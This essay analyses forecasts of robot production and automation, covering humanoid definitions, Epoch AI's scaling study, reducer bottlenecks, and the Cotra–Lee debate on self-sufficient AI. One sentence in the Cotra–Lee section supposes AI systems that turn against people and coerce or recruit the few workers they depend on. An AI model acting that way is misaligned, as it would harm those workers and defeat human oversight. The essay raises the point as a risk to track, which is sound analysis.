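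Judging by results can hide how much human help a machine receives, as driverless cars also show. When Brooks made dated predictions in 2018, "self-driving car" meant one that took people wherever they asked with no further human input. By 2025 the term covered cars with an empty driver's seat and a remote operator who watched and sometimes intervened. The passenger gets the same ride either way, but the company pays for different amounts of labour. A rule based only on results would therefore have to state how much human help it allows.

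### Jack Clark's two-legged forecast

UnHerd quotes Clark's forecast that two-legged robots will "begin to do useful work" with tradespeople by April 2028. The forecast requires a body with two legs, though probably not a head, so a wheeled robot that passed tools to an electrician all day would not count.

Apart from legs, the forecast requires very little. The robots only have to "begin" doing "useful" work, with a person working alongside them. A handful of humanoids carrying pipes for plumbers could satisfy it. Digit and Figure 02 have arguably done useful work already, but in a warehouse and a car plant rather than with tradespeople.

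That makes the forecast easier to reconcile with his doubts of 2025. He wrote then that the best automation was coming from very specific hardware and from "carefully structuring your system around a few core tasks". He warned against expecting two-legged robots to bring a massive improvement in automation in the short term. A few robots on building sites by 2028 wouldn't be a massive improvement, so both statements could be right.

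UnHerd considers two explanations for Clark's greater optimism. The robots may have improved, as the half-marathon suggests, or Clark may expect AI to advance so fast that it removes the remaining obstacles. Rapid AI progress would help robots of every shape, so it is a reason to expect more automation but not legged robots in particular. UnHerd guesses that two-legged assistants will come fairly soon but may be a stopgap until industries find a completely different way of making things.

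### The vote on 2050

A robotics conference in China staged a debate on whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. About 3,000 people who work in robotics attended. Roughly 80% voted no beforehand, and the share rose to 90% after the arguments.

Goldberg, who co-wrote an account of the session for a scientific journal, attributes the result partly to experts knowing the limits of today's machines. The interviewer asked whether roboticists might share a blind spot, since their careers depend on people taking their field seriously without overhyping it. Goldberg replied that the technology isn't ready yet.

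The vote is poor evidence about when robots will be able to do physical work, because the motion combines several claims. A yes vote requires believing that by 2050 robots will be able to do most workers' jobs, employers will have replaced those workers, and the replacements will be humanoid. Goldberg interprets "humanoid" strictly, as having a head, a body, legs, two arms, and hands with fingers. By that definition, a roboticist who was certain that wheeled arms and driverless vehicles would do nearly all physical work by 2040 should have voted no.

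The argument that swayed the audience had little to do with bodies either. Goldberg credits Andra Keay, a panellist, who pointed out that unemployment in the United States had stayed roughly level through a century of inventions, including the car, the computer and the mobile phone. That is a reason to doubt that robots will leave people without work, but not that they will be able to do today's jobs. Cars replaced horses even as car factories took on workers.

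### Forecasts that count only humanoids

Several investment banks publish forecasts for humanoids alone. Morgan Stanley forecasts $4.7 trillion over 25 years, and Goldman Sachs predicted in 2024 that the humanoid market would reach $38 billion by 2035. These forecasts cover different periods, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean the banks disagree.

A total of this kind can mislead readers who take it as a forecast of automation, because it can be low when robots are automating a lot of work and high when they are automating very little. It leaves out Amazon's stowing robots and DYNA's towel folders, however much work they do, but includes the full price of a humanoid that a shop buys to wave at customers. Counterpoint's estimate, mentioned earlier, suggests that most of the humanoids shipped recently were for purposes other than ordinary work.

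Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally…* (2024) is slightly better in this respect, because it counts only humanoids sold for domestic tasks. In October 2025, the median forecast was 3.47 million sold before 2031, but only 23 people had answered. Whether a wheeled home robot counts depends on who applies the word "humanoid".

### A word that won't stay still

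Brooks warns that the meaning of "humanoid" will change, as happened with the names of earlier technologies. "Flying car" used to mean a vehicle that could drive on roads and fly. It now means an electric aircraft with several rotors that carries passengers between landing sites and never drives.

He expects humanoids to lose their human features one at a time over about fifteen years. First, wheels will replace their feet, and nothing that looks like legs will remain. Later versions will have one arm or three, mostly with parallel jaws or suction cups in place of fingers. Some will have cameras in their hands, or low on the body to watch the ground. Eventually there will be many machines for different specialised jobs, and people will call all of them humanoid robots.

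The first step has already happened in the Chinese industry count described earlier, where wheeled models made up almost half of the new humanoids. The total therefore depends heavily on whether wheeled models are classed as humanoids.

If Brooks is right, a bank's forecast of a huge humanoid market could come true even if few of the robots sold could walk. The bank could fairly claim to have been right because of the sales figures, and so could Brooks, because the machines had the wheels and grippers he had said would work. But their original disagreement about legs and hands would remain unresolved.

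Measurements prevent this problem better than names do. The Manifold rule about height, weight and carrying a box for 10 metres will mean much the same in 2033 as it does now, provided its author defines "walk". Liu and colleagues' four body classes would also work, since a question could ask for M-Full robots, which clearly need legs and dexterous hands. A forecaster who cares only about the work can avoid the problem by leaving out the word "humanoid".

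## How fast could each kind of robot be produced?

Robots that can do a job have little effect until factories have built them in large numbers. A forecast of automated work therefore needs a production estimate, which depends on the type of robot because a humanoid has many more precise joints than a cart or a drone.

In their study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière approached the question in two ways. They first used past wars to judge how far a surge in demand might raise current growth rates, then looked at how quickly manufacturers could build factories and obtain parts. They assumed that ordinary managers and workers would run the expansion, and mostly left out robots that build other robots.

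| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The five rows have no separate entry for two-armed wheeled robots, the humanoid's closest rivals. Some market researchers count these as humanoids.

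### Why the six-month doubling is doubtful

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend for two reasons. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so current sales are a poor guide to demand for working robots. They have more confidence in the ten-month doubling for quadrupeds, which companies buy for inspection and security. They still count the humanoid trend as weak evidence of fast growth, partly because makers have not yet invested much in automated production lines.

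The doubling time makes an enormous difference to a long-range forecast. If it is d months, then

output in 2031 = 16,000 × 2^(72/d)

| Doubling time | Doublings in six years | Humanoids built in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 65.5 million |
| 7 months | 10.3 | 20 million |
| 10 months | 7.2 | 2.4 million |
| 12 months | 6 | 1 million |

Using a doubling time of ten months instead of six makes the result 28 times smaller. Denain and Rivière extrapolate to "a world with ~75 million humanoids" in 2031. That seems to be a running total rather than one year's output, because their matching figure for drones is 312 million, while yearly drone output would reach only about 73 million on the same trend.

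Humanoid shipments in 2026 have grown a little more slowly than the trend of doubling every six months, which would bring the year's total to 64,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts just over 22,000 in the first half, and IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports Counterpoint's third-quarter count as just over 16,000. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, a doubling time of just under seven months.

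Most of the third quarter's growth came from parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage, which supports Denain and Rivière's doubts about the trend.

Estimates of how many humanoids have been shipped also differ. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites the firm Smart Analytics Global's count of 19,100 worldwide. But Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry body's figure of over 40,000 for China alone. Part of the disagreement is over which robots count as humanoids. According to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), the Chinese maker Unitree objects to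 including AgiBot's wheeled models and says it would lead the market if they were excluded.

An error in the starting count matters much less than an error in the growth rate. If the true figure for 2025 were twice as high, every later total would arrive only one doubling time sooner.

Market researchers expect growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million shipments in 2030, and IDC (2026) forecasts 510,000. Both imply a doubling time of about 12 months, starting from 16,000 in 2025. But these are forecasts of a market that develops gradually, and Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work.

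### What a surge in demand could do

The table compares annual output growth rates before and after a sudden increase in demand. The last column gives the growth rate after the increase divided by the rate before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
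| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

They use ratios of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the highest ratio, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones. Quadruped output currently grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that growth factor by 1.4 or 2.2 shortens the doubling time from ten months to between five and eight months.

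For humanoids, they suppose that the doubling time lengthens to nine months and that yearly output reaches 200,000 by the end of 2027, when the surge begins. A nine-month doubling is growth of about 2.52 times a year. With a ratio r, three years of faster growth give

output at the end of 2030 = 200,000 × (2.52 × r)³

The result is 8.8 million a year for r = 1.4 and 34 million for r = 2.2, close to the study's rounded range of 10 to 30 million. This method can't show whether manufacturers could get the factories and parts, so the study checked those separately.

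A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Converting a car plant in the West could take six to ten months. Much of 2028 would therefore be spent building capacity. Making ten million humanoids a year would require around 110 million square feet of factory, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This assumes annual output of 0.09 humanoids per square foot, which is 60% of the target for Agility's RoboFab. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so even 60% of its target is at least 12 times its current output.

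### The gearbox limit

Most robot parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would use a tiny share. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gearboxes between motors and joints. A motor spins fast with little turning force, and the reducer trades some of that speed for enough force to lift an arm or a leg.

For each part,

most robots per year = world output of the part ÷ number in each robot

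and the lowest result sets the limit for the whole robot. The study counts three main types of reducer. Its figures imply 12 strain wave gears per humanoid, though the text gives only the resulting ceiling.

| Type of reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Most humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

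Two types of component, one of them planetary reducers, run out at 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the output of 2025. Doubling the supply of planetary reducers alone would not allow more humanoids to be built, because the other component would still run out. Strain wave gears run out next, at a million humanoids, followed by torque sensors and the encoders that measure joint angles, both at 1.25 million, and roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, at 1.5 million.

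These are theoretical limits, because they assume that every reducer in the world goes into a humanoid. Industrial arms already use many of them. Quadrupeds need planetary reducers too, so the world couldn't reach the humanoid and quadruped ceilings at once. The study's ceiling of 750,000 quadrupeds implies four planetary reducers each, compared with six for a humanoid.

### What a wheeled base would change

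Replacing the legs with wheels removes the hips, knees and ankles. Denain and Rivière say planetary reducers serve load-bearing joints such as the thighs, while cycloidal ones are common in elbows. If all six planetary reducers are in the legs, a wheeled base removes the first limit, since wheels can use ordinary gearboxes. But if all four cycloidal reducers are in the arms, the ceiling stays at 500,000.

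A two-armed robot has only two elbows, though, so the other two cycloidal reducers could be in the shoulders or the hips. If they are in the hips, removing the legs doubles the production ceiling. The arms might not need cycloidal reducers at all, since humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) describes arms that use strain wave gears and legs that use low-ratio drives. The table covers each possibility, using the study's supply figures.

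| Design | Planetary | Cycloidal | Strain wave | Most robots per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's humanoid | 6 | 4 | 12 | 500,000 |
| Wheeled, all cycloidal reducers in the arms | 0 | 4 | 12 | 500,000 |
| Wheeled, half the cycloidal reducers were in the hips | 0 | 2 | 12 | 1,000,000 |
| Wheeled, strain wave gears replace the cycloidal ones | 0 | 0 | 16 | 750,000 |

A wheeled base therefore raises the production ceiling by at most a factor of two, and possibly not at all. The gain could be larger if some of the strain wave gears were also in the legs. Removing an arm may help as much as removing the legs. A one-armed wheeled robot with two cycloidal reducers and six strain wave gears would have a ceiling of a million robots, so the same parts could make twice as many robots for a task that needs only one arm.

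The ceiling on production can also rise without changing the robots' shape. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) presents a small research humanoid with 3D-printed cycloidal gears. These gears are cheap, but they are less stiff and wear out sooner. The German firm Schaeffler also plans to mass-produce strain wave gearboxes for humanoids from 2027, according to humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres but no clean room, so Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

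### The cost of complicated hands

The humanoid in these calculations has fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière say Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if such hands became standard.

Their basic humanoid has 22 reducers, so tripling that would add 44. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of those gears, and today's supply would be enough for only about 214,000 robots a year. Even that may be too high, because reducers for fingers are much smaller and existing factories may not be able to make them in such numbers. Hands that use tendons or other kinds of gear would use less of this supply.

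The industry that makes jointed hands is also small. Half a million two-handed humanoids would need a million hands, but the Chinese firm Agilink had made just over 15,000 by October 2026, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026).

A gripper with one motor avoids nearly all of this. The choice of hand could therefore affect production more than the choice between legs and wheels. If robots with simple grippers can do most warehouse and factory work, manufacturers can build far more of them before running short of parts.

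### The ranges for the end of 2030

Combining factories and parts, Denain and Rivière estimate yearly production rates three years after a surge that begins at the end of 2027.

| Kind of robot | Clearly or probably achievable | More ambitious | Near the limit or very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
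| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The authors treat 8 to 15 million as a good central estimate for quadrupeds. The humanoid figures are lower than those from the wartime comparison because factories and reducer production take time to expand. Drone production can grow sooner because small workshops can assemble drones, as they have in Ukraine, and the main shortages would be of propellers and possibly chips.

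The study's only estimate for wheeled robots comes from its growth method, which gives a single range for wheeled robots and drones of 150 to 600 million a year. It gives no range for arms, but its doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature kinds of robot imply about 3 to 8 million a year. Arms might not reach that, because they would compete with humanoids for reducers.

Arms could therefore be about as numerous as humanoids even after a surge that favours both. The totals also don't measure how much work the robots do, because a vacuum cleaner and a machine that unloads lorries all night each count as one wheeled robot.

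### Could car factories make a billion?

A much higher estimate comes from Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He starts from the world's output of about 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kg each. If factories switched to 80 kg robots and made half as much by weight, they could produce

90 million × 1,500 × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching it might take less than five years. Without car factories, he says, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year. At 30% annual growth, which he says many large companies have sustained, it would take about 44 years. His shorter estimate therefore depends almost entirely on converting car plants.

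Weight is a poor basis for the conversion because a humanoid needs more processing per kilogram than a car. Much of a car is pressed steel, while much of a humanoid consists of motors, gears and sensors. One reader suggested assuming that humanoid parts take twice as much work per kilogram, which would halve Todd's result. A commenter on Todd's page expects the main delays to come from suppliers, fine tolerances and calibrating each robot's many joints, and thinks the expansion would take 20 years.

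Todd's figure may need a larger correction, based on Denain and Rivière's figures for factory space. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, and they assume humanoid plants would make 0.09 robots. By that measure, a humanoid needs about as much factory space as a car, although it weighs about a nineteenth as much. Converting every car plant in the world would yield about 81 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Even that output would require 486 million planetary reducers a year, 162 times current production.

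Todd doubts that robots will stay humanoid. His formula accounts for the body only through its weight, so lighter robots produce a higher estimate of how many can be built. Car plants might be able to build a simple wheeled robot with one arm more easily than its weight suggests, because it has fewer joints to make and calibrate.

Tesla is now trying to convert part of a car plant to robot production. It removed the Model S and Model X lines at Fremont, California, in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). In October 2026 it announced the first production-quality Optimus robots from the new line. Musk said that reaching 20,000 a week would take at least a year. That rate, about a million a year, is twice what Epoch AI's reducer figures allow for the whole world, so reaching it would require either a larger supply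 of reducers or an Optimus that uses fewer of the scarce types.

Tesla cleared the factory floor quickly, but it still has to debug about 10,000 components and production parts and solve its problems with hands and with the supply of rare-earth magnets. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) quotes Musk calling Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made". Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla has not said how many robots the line has produced.

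### A wartime comparison

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, reached a billion humanoids a year by a different route, supposing that people treated humanoids as the key to winning a world war. From a quick look at the Second World War, he thought combat aircraft output had risen about tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. He guessed that humanoid production could grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

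But tenfold growth lasted only a year or two in his own description of the war. If humanoid output grew tenfold for two years and doubled in each of the next three, it would reach

10,000 × 10² × 2³ = 8 million a year

which is within Denain and Rivière's 5 to 10 million. With their figure for American fighter planes, 2.8-fold growth a year, it would reach only about 1.7 million. Wartime experience therefore supports millions of humanoids a year much better than a billion.

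Kokotajlo called his numbers wild guesses. He also guessed that if superintelligent AI ran the expansion, production would reach a billion robots a year within about one year. That guess can't be checked against historical production, because no past expansion had such help.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, considers what happens once AI and machines can do all physical work, including making more machines. In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers, perhaps raising physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots take over the factories, and in the third, very small machines eventually build almost anything. The note gives two estimates of how fast the number of robots could double at the start of the second stage.

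The first estimate compares the value of factories and equipment with what they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. (The note prints both figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) Forethought thinks better management by AI could make factories two to four times as productive, and estimates a year or less, regardless of the robots' shape.

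The second estimate does assume humanoids, and Forethought gives it less weight. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would raise that to between one and two years, and free AI labour would lower it to about one year. The note's appendix ends with a less precise estimate of doubling times, "on the order of a few years".

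Even here, the human shape matters only if it affects what the robot costs or what it can do. A $50,000 wheeled machine that did half as much useful work as the humanoid would also pay for itself in five months. The growth rate depends on a human-like body only if some essential part of the work would be impossible or much more expensive with other machines.

Forethought expects many of the first machines to be humanoid because most equipment is designed for people, but thinks redesigned machines would later be much more efficient. It also expects groups of factories to reproduce themselves collectively, so no single robot has to build a copy of itself.

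*Toward deep automation* argues that humanoids would have only a small role in this. In its example, a product needs 1,000 motions, and a chain of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion, could do the work of 1,000 general robots. If each device cost a hundredth as much as a robot and worked ten times as fast, the chain would produce 1,000 times as much for the same money. The numbers are illustrative, and the advantage requires a product that factories make in huge quantities. Factories make motors, gears and screws in such quantities, so specialised machines could do most of the work of making humanoids too.

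Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought calculates that if robots follow the average for the whole economy, every three doublings in their number would make them twice as easy to build and so double the growth rate. If each of the first three doublings took a year, the next three would take 1.5 years in total and the three after that nine months. Robot numbers would then rise 512-fold in 5.25 years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant growth rate.

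That calculation ignores resource shortages. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* argues that the note underestimates the shortest possible doubling time for a solar-powered, self-copying factory because of the energy involved. Such a limit would apply to robots of any shape.

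## Why do forecasts for automating all physical work differ by decades?

Forecasters who agree about how fast factories could build robots can still disagree by decades about when machines will no longer need people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss "self-sufficient AI", Cotra's term for AI systems that, together with the factories, mines, power plants and robots that support them, could maintain themselves and keep growing without human labour.

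Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed the milestone because people disagree about what "artificial general intelligence" means. She predicted that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AI systems left behind could probably keep growing for centuries.

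Self-sufficiency differs somewhat from automating all physical work. AI systems with no people to look after wouldn't have to cut hair or nurse the sick, but they would have to mine quartz, make chips and repair the power grid. They would also need to have the robots already, or build them before the power failed.

The gap between the two forecasts has several parts, and only some of them involve the shape of the robots.

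| Question | Cotra | Lee | Does body shape matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds robots back? | Mainly their control | Hands, durability and cost | Partly |
| Who does the last few per cent of tasks? | General-purpose robots | People, until humanoids can | Yes |
| Will robots last long enough? | Gives no estimate | Not close yet | A little |
| How long does mass production take? | Extrapolate, once a trend exists | 10 to 20 years from a good prototype | A little |
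| Can AI learn unwritten factory knowledge? | Yes, by training or experiment | Perhaps not quickly | No |
| Could something other than robots do it? | Yes, possibly first | Perhaps, after decades | No |

### Bodies or brains?

Cotra thinks humanoids are not very useful yet mainly because their control systems are poor, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too. He points to the human hand's touch sensors and precise movements, and to the human body's ability to work for decades.

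Cotra and Lee disagree much less about AI itself. Cotra recalls Lee writing on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years but lacked enough bodies to operate. Most of the gap between their forecasts must therefore come from different views about the physical world.

In Physical Intelligence's household tests, a better model accounted for most of the difference in performance, which supports Cotra's view on control. But the tests lasted only minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether a robot could work in a mine for ten years.

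Cotra also suggests a weaker milestone, in which AI runs everything but people supply the bodies, wearing cameras and earpieces and following the AI's instructions. Lee thinks this would be possible "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. This is the closest he comes to estimating how much delay the robots themselves cause.

Ajeya Cotra's estimate for a similar step is much shorter. She expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, an interview summary. That AI could direct human workers to build its first robots, and within one or two years machines could run chip factories, do repairs and gather raw materials without human labour.

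The two estimates begin from slightly different points, but they suggest that robot bodies account for at least eight years of the gap, and possibly much more, since "or longer" has no upper limit. In March 2026 Cotra wrote that she had underestimated AI capabilities again, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026). Recent AI progress mostly affects the software part of the forecast, because faster progress in software isn't evidence that parts such as elbow motors will last longer.

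### The last 1%

Lee expects most automation to come from specialised machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor. They are cheaper and more durable than humanoids, and a person can do whatever the machines can't, such as carrying parts to the arm or repairing it. He thinks companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job this way, hire someone for the rest, and expand production.

If machines do a share f of the labour needed for each unit of output, the same number of workers can produce more:

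output per worker = old output per worker ÷ (1 − f)

| Share of labour done by machines | Highest output per worker | Workers needed for the old output, per 1,000 before | Output if all the people disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1× | 1,000 | None |
| 90% | 10× | 100 | None |
| 95% | 20× | 50 | None |
| 99% | 100× | 10 | None |
| 99.9% | 1,000× | 1 | None |
| 100% | No limit from labour | 0 | Continues |

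The last column assumes that the remaining human tasks are essential. If nobody can reconnect a broken power cable, it doesn't matter that machines do the other 99% of the work at the power station.

A forecaster can therefore expect enormous economic change soon but self-sufficient AI only much later. If machines do 90% of physical labour by 2036 and 99% by 2046, output per worker in physical jobs could rise tenfold in each decade. That is about 26% a year for 20 years, compared with the usual few per cent a year in rich countries. But if machines can't do the last essential task until 2076, which is roughly Lee's median, self-sufficiency would still be 30 years away in 2046.

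Automating 99% of the work could deliver at most a hundredfold gain. Reaching that limit would require far more machines, energy and raw materials, and enough customers for the extra goods. The remaining work would also have to fill the workers' time, and Lee explains why it might not. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one task, someone has to be at that mine even if the task doesn't fill their day.

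Suppose a large mine needs 200 workers and machines take over 99% of the work. Two workers can do the rest, so output per worker rises a hundredfold. At a remote pumping station that needs five workers, the same level of automation would leave a twentieth of one person's work. If somebody still has to be on site, output per worker rises only fivefold. One repairer could look after 20 such stations if they were close enough to travel between.

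Scattered tasks therefore reduce the economic gain and raise the number of people AI would depend on. Cotra guesses it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and thinks thousands might eventually be enough. If the number today is 30 million, automating 99% of the labour leaves 300,000 people. Reaching 3,000 would require machines to do 99.99% of it, even if none of the remaining workers' time were wasted. Lee doubts thousands would ever be enough, though he isn't sure whether the true number is in the millions or far higher.

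Cotra wants to track this number because it affects the risk from AI systems that turn against people. A system that needed only a few hundred human workers might be able to coerce or recruit them.

### Cheaper than a person, or able to do without one?

Cotra accepts the argument about the last 1%, and a later Planned Obsolescence post illustrates it with farming. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, but they would fall by 100% if people stopped working, because tractors and harvesters can't run a farm alone.

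She defines "adequacy" as the point at which machines can first produce anything in an industry without people. The industry reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow it more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase productivity.

These terms show a weakness in Lee's argument. He often argues that employers will find it cheaper to hire a person for the last 1%, but adequacy requires only that robots can do the job, even if hiring a person is cheaper.

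Suppose a person does one hour of work for every 99 hours done by machines. A clumsy robot could do the person's work, but it would take 20 hours. If the robot costs $8.30 an hour and the person costs $25, the robot's work would cost $166, so it would make sense for the employer to hire the person. If there were no people, using the robot would raise total machine time from 99 hours to 119, an increase of about 20%, which would be inconvenient but manageable.

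An economy could employ people for the last 1% of physical work and still be close to self-sufficient. Lee's argument is much stronger where no machine can do the task at any price, or where clumsy robots don't exist yet because nobody had a reason to buy them. Cotra thinks the AI industry would automate its own production within a couple of years of being able to, because companies want chips sooner. Lee asks whether human labour is what slows chip factories down. If it isn't, firms have less reason to buy robots that cost more than people, and the last human jobs could survive for a long time.

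Lee also thinks that humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks if they were very cheap and reliable, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines with "bigger knobs". He would take a large number of these robots as a sign that he was wrong and that self-sufficiency might come relatively soon. On this view, durability and cost matter more than closely copying the human hand. But some tasks would remain undone, and replacing the controls on existing equipment would take a lot of labour.

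### Do the last tasks need a humanoid?

The robot's assumed body matters most to these two forecasts. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the tasks that specialised machines don't do, much as general language models took over mental tasks that nobody had automated individually. Her argument requires robots that can learn many jobs, but they don't have to look like people.

Lee says replacing people will require humanoids, but his examples don't clearly support that. He mentions workers who climb telephone poles and move through crawl spaces to connect fibre-optic cables. A smaller body would suit a crawl space better, and a machine with four gripping limbs might be safer on a pole. These jobs need a mobile robot that can handle awkward objects. As shown earlier, requiring one body for all of them can't make automation happen sooner.

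Humanoids could still be the most practical choice if the remaining tasks were numerous, rare and very different from each other. Nobody would design a special robot for a job that comes up twice a year at one mine. Ladders, valves and hand tools already suit a human body, so a humanoid could do many such jobs before anyone had studied them.

Cotra and Lee would therefore disagree about what it meant if specialised robots spread quickly through chip factories and power plants while humanoids remained rare. Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role. He calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine" and would shorten his forecast if they were taking over a growing share of jobs.

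Forecasters would learn most from a study that Cotra proposes, which would list every step in making and powering AI chips and record what people and robots do at each one. Repeating the study every year would show whether people were doing fewer of the tasks, whatever kind of robot replaced them, and whether the tasks still left to people had anything in common that a humanoid could make use of.

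### When does the production clock start?

Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion cost-effective robots. If his median forecast is 50 years, he must expect most of that time, roughly 30 to 40 years, to pass before there is a good enough prototype.

Cotra's example of output that doubles every year gives a timeline well within the range of Lee's scaling estimate. Starting from the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025, annual doubling would bring the total built to 100 million during 2037 and a billion during 2040, or about 12 to 15 years after 2025.

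The forecasts differ mainly because Cotra and Lee disagree about whether the trend towards full automation has begun. Cotra suggests that today's humanoids may already count as its beginning, while Lee would start counting only from a robot with a person's abilities and durability. Better production forecasts wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about whether the robots now being built are the right kind to count.

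Cotra and Lee also seem to differ on how many robots are needed. Under annual doubling, factories would have built about 33 million humanoids by the end of 2035. That could be enough for Cotra, who speaks of millions of bodies to sustain a reasonably large AI population, but it would be only a third of Lee's lower figure. Specialised machines would reduce the number of humanoids needed in either case.

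### How long a robot lasts

The 33 million robots would be much less impressive if they kept breaking. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to return to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. The table shows how many robots would be working at the end of 2035 if output doubled every year and nobody repaired broken robots.

| Working life | Robots still working at the end of 2035 |
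|---|---|
| One week | About 315,000 |
| One year | About 16 million |
| Five years | About 32 million |

In practice, owners would repair many of the robots, but repairs take labour and spare parts. The robots wouldn't be self-sufficient if people did this work, and part of the fleet would be occupied with repairs if other robots did it.

Better software can reduce the strain on a robot's joints, but it can't repair a worn gearbox. Lee suggests that the human body may have a lasting advantage because its cells repair themselves. He compares the problem to building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch, which engineers still can't do although they build excellent aeroplanes.

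A robot's durability mostly doesn't depend on its shape. A wheeled arm also has motors and bearings that wear out, though it has fewer joints than a humanoid and is less likely to damage itself in a fall. Limited durability is therefore a reason to forecast a later date for any body, and a somewhat stronger reason when the forecast assumes legs and complicated hands.

Lee's favourite example of slow progress is Starship's delivery robot, which is a box on wheels rather than a humanoid and travels at four miles an hour. When Lee visited the company's robots at George Mason University, they worked well and he thought they might soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. He suspects that low profit margins, maintenance and the need for greater reliability slowed their spread.

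The Starship case is good evidence that a simple body doesn't guarantee fast adoption. It is weaker evidence about chip factories, where the profits from automation could be much larger than in food delivery. It also provides little evidence about whether robots could do the work if there were no people to compete with.

### Knowledge and stranger machines

Some of the disagreement would remain even if perfect robot bodies were available tomorrow. Lee thinks it might take decades to restart the semiconductor industry if all its employees disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, because thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

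Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that future AI may be able to read the textbooks, try things and learn from its mistakes. The second reply is persuasive for experiments that are quick and cheap, but less so when each failed attempt ruins a batch of chips or takes weeks, because intelligence doesn't speed up every physical process.

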